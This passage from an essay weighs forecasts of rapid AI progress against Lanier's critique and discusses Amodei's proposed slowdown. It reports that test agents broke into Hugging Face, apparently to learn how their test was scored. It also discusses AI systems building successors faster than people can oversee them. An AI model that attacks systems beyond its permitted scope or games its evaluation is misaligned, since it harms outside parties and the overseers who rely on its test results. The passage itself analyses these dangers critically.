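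The reply also gives four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, learn more from it, run many at once, and choose better ones. A discovery that required 1,000 month-long experiments would take 83 years if they were run one after another. A laboratory that could run 100 at once would finish in ten months, and so would a scientist who chose so well that ten experiments were enough. If each of those ten depends on the result of the one before, extra laboratories do not help. Learning whether a treatment adds thirty years to people's lives may take decades, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

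Kelly's criticism of a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, in a few hours has since been tested. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted many such shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Its predictions made many later experiments unnecessary, but thinking had not replaced the earlier ones, because AlphaFold relied on what it had learned from more than 100,000 shapes that scientists had determined by experiment over about half a century.

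The disagreement extends to medicine. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Testing a new drug in people usually takes several years, so his forecast leaves little time to find the cures unless testing also becomes much faster.

Another possible limit is that machines trained on human writing may not be able to form concepts that people lack. *From AGI to ASI* describes a hypothetical model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity without calculus or the concept of electromagnetism. If machines have to find such concepts in raw observations and then test them, their knowledge may grow only as fast as experiments allow. But the comparison is a little unfair to machines, since people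 also needed more than two centuries of observation and mathematics after Newton to work out the theory.

### Danger without omniscience

A machine can be dangerous without knowing everything, or even very much. Joy feared self-copying machines that need no intelligence at all. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would need a large enough advantage over the people defending against it and a way to use that advantage.

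Part of the advantage can come from repeated attempts that each take little effort. If each attempt to break into a network has a 0.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The attacker does not have to know in advance which one will work. Real attempts are not independent, and defenders may notice the early ones, but an attacker who can keep trying needs much less foresight than one who has a single chance.

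In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring system worked. These agents were far from omniscient, since they apparently attacked to get information they lacked.

In January, Amodei had already described a danger of this kind as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explained as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates, work at machine speed and coordinate flawlessly. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned that superhuman intelligence would do civilization-level damage unless people acted quickly and sensibly. Nobel laureates can be ignorant outside their own fields, so the threat he described comes from ability, numbers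 and speed.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei went further: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason was that AI systems increasingly help to develop the next generation. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he feared this could outpace the ability of developers and regulators to understand and control the systems. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face, because he thought more capable agents could make a similar attack far worse.

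His argument does not require an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining, but safety work can fall behind even when progress is merely fast.

Amodei was not asking for a complete stop or a ban on training, as Mint's *Viral* made clear. He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators get the same access to a company's systems as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic would do this on its own.
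2. Leading AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary.
3. Democratic countries seek wider coordination with authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said his company would give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, also endorsed the call but doubted that research itself would slow down. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

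Musk's suggestion would do little to slow a sequence of models that each design the next. Withholding a model would keep the public from misusing it, but the company could still use it to build its successor. A slowdown would have to cover companies' internal use of their models, which outsiders could check only with the kind of access Amodei proposed.

The agreement may not last. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. *From AGI to ASI* includes deliberate slowdown among the possible brakes on progress, but suggests that economic and military competition could override it. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since rules that slow everyone down may help the companies already in front. Quartz called his January essay partly a "positioning statement".

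### The comparison with religion

Lanier had been describing expectations like these in religious terms since 2000. He called AI a belief system rather than a technology. He wrote that the belief that machines were about to take over shared a doctrine of "historical predestination" with some of history's worst ideologies.

In 2010 Lanier compared the singularity with the Rapture, the event in which some American evangelicals believe the virtuous will suddenly disappear to heaven before hell on Earth begins. People who expect the Rapture soon may see little point in fixing the problems of this life, and Lanier argued that people who expect the singularity soon may likewise stop designing technology to serve humans. This can happen, but the expectation can also have the opposite effect. Amodei, who expects very powerful machines soon, asked for more time to make them safe.

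A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. An astronomer who calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth next year is predicting a kind of apocalypse, and the sensible response is to check the calculation. The resemblance is a better reason to discount the believers' confidence than to reject the belief, especially if they badly want the prediction to come true. Kelly noted that Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day to reach the age of 97 in 2045, when he expected technology to make him immortal. That is a good reason to check Kurzweil's dates carefully, but not evidence that they are wrong.

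Kurzweil denied that he was predicting doom or that any particular story was inevitable. He regarded the coming changes as "neither utopian nor dystopian". But he also wrote that evolution would continue at its exponential pace and was moving in a "spiritual direction", so Lanier's comparison had some basis.

Lanier added that the Rapture and the singularity "can never be verified by the living". He meant versions in which people die and continue inside a computer, or in which a new superconsciousness instantly wipes them out. Researchers can, however, test the claim that computers can design their own successors by checking whether a machine has built a better one.

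Lanier accused the believers of relying on faith, but he admitted that his own decision to leave computers outside his circle of empathy also rested partly on faith. He thought there might be some truth in ideas about the singularity over thousands or millions of years, so much of his disagreement with the believers was about timing.

### Control and responsibility

Lanier's other moral charge, which does not depend on the comparison with religion, is that there is "no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." He too expected technology to bring huge and sudden changes, but he thought individual people who did specific things would be responsible for them. He also expected humans to remain in control, for better or worse.

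People can be responsible for something they no longer control. A man who lets a dangerous dog off its lead can't control what it does next, and that is why he is to blame when it bites someone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, so Lanier was too confident about control. But people at OpenAI chose to run the test and decided how many agents to use and how to isolate them, and the agents' autonomy does not excuse those decisions.

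Kurzweil agreed that "our destiny is in our hands", but he took "our hands" to include technology. On that view, a machine's decision could count as humanity's even if no person had made it or could have stopped it. Lanier's objection is useful here because it draws attention to the people who gave the machine the power to decide.

Lanier also warned that treating technology as autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". If each company keeps building because it expects the others to, their belief that a race is inevitable can make it so. Amodei argued that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He may be right that one company could change little by stopping alone, but the race consists of decisions by companies and governments, and together they could make different ones. Amodei's second and third steps would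 require them to do that, and he acknowledged that the third would be considerably harder.
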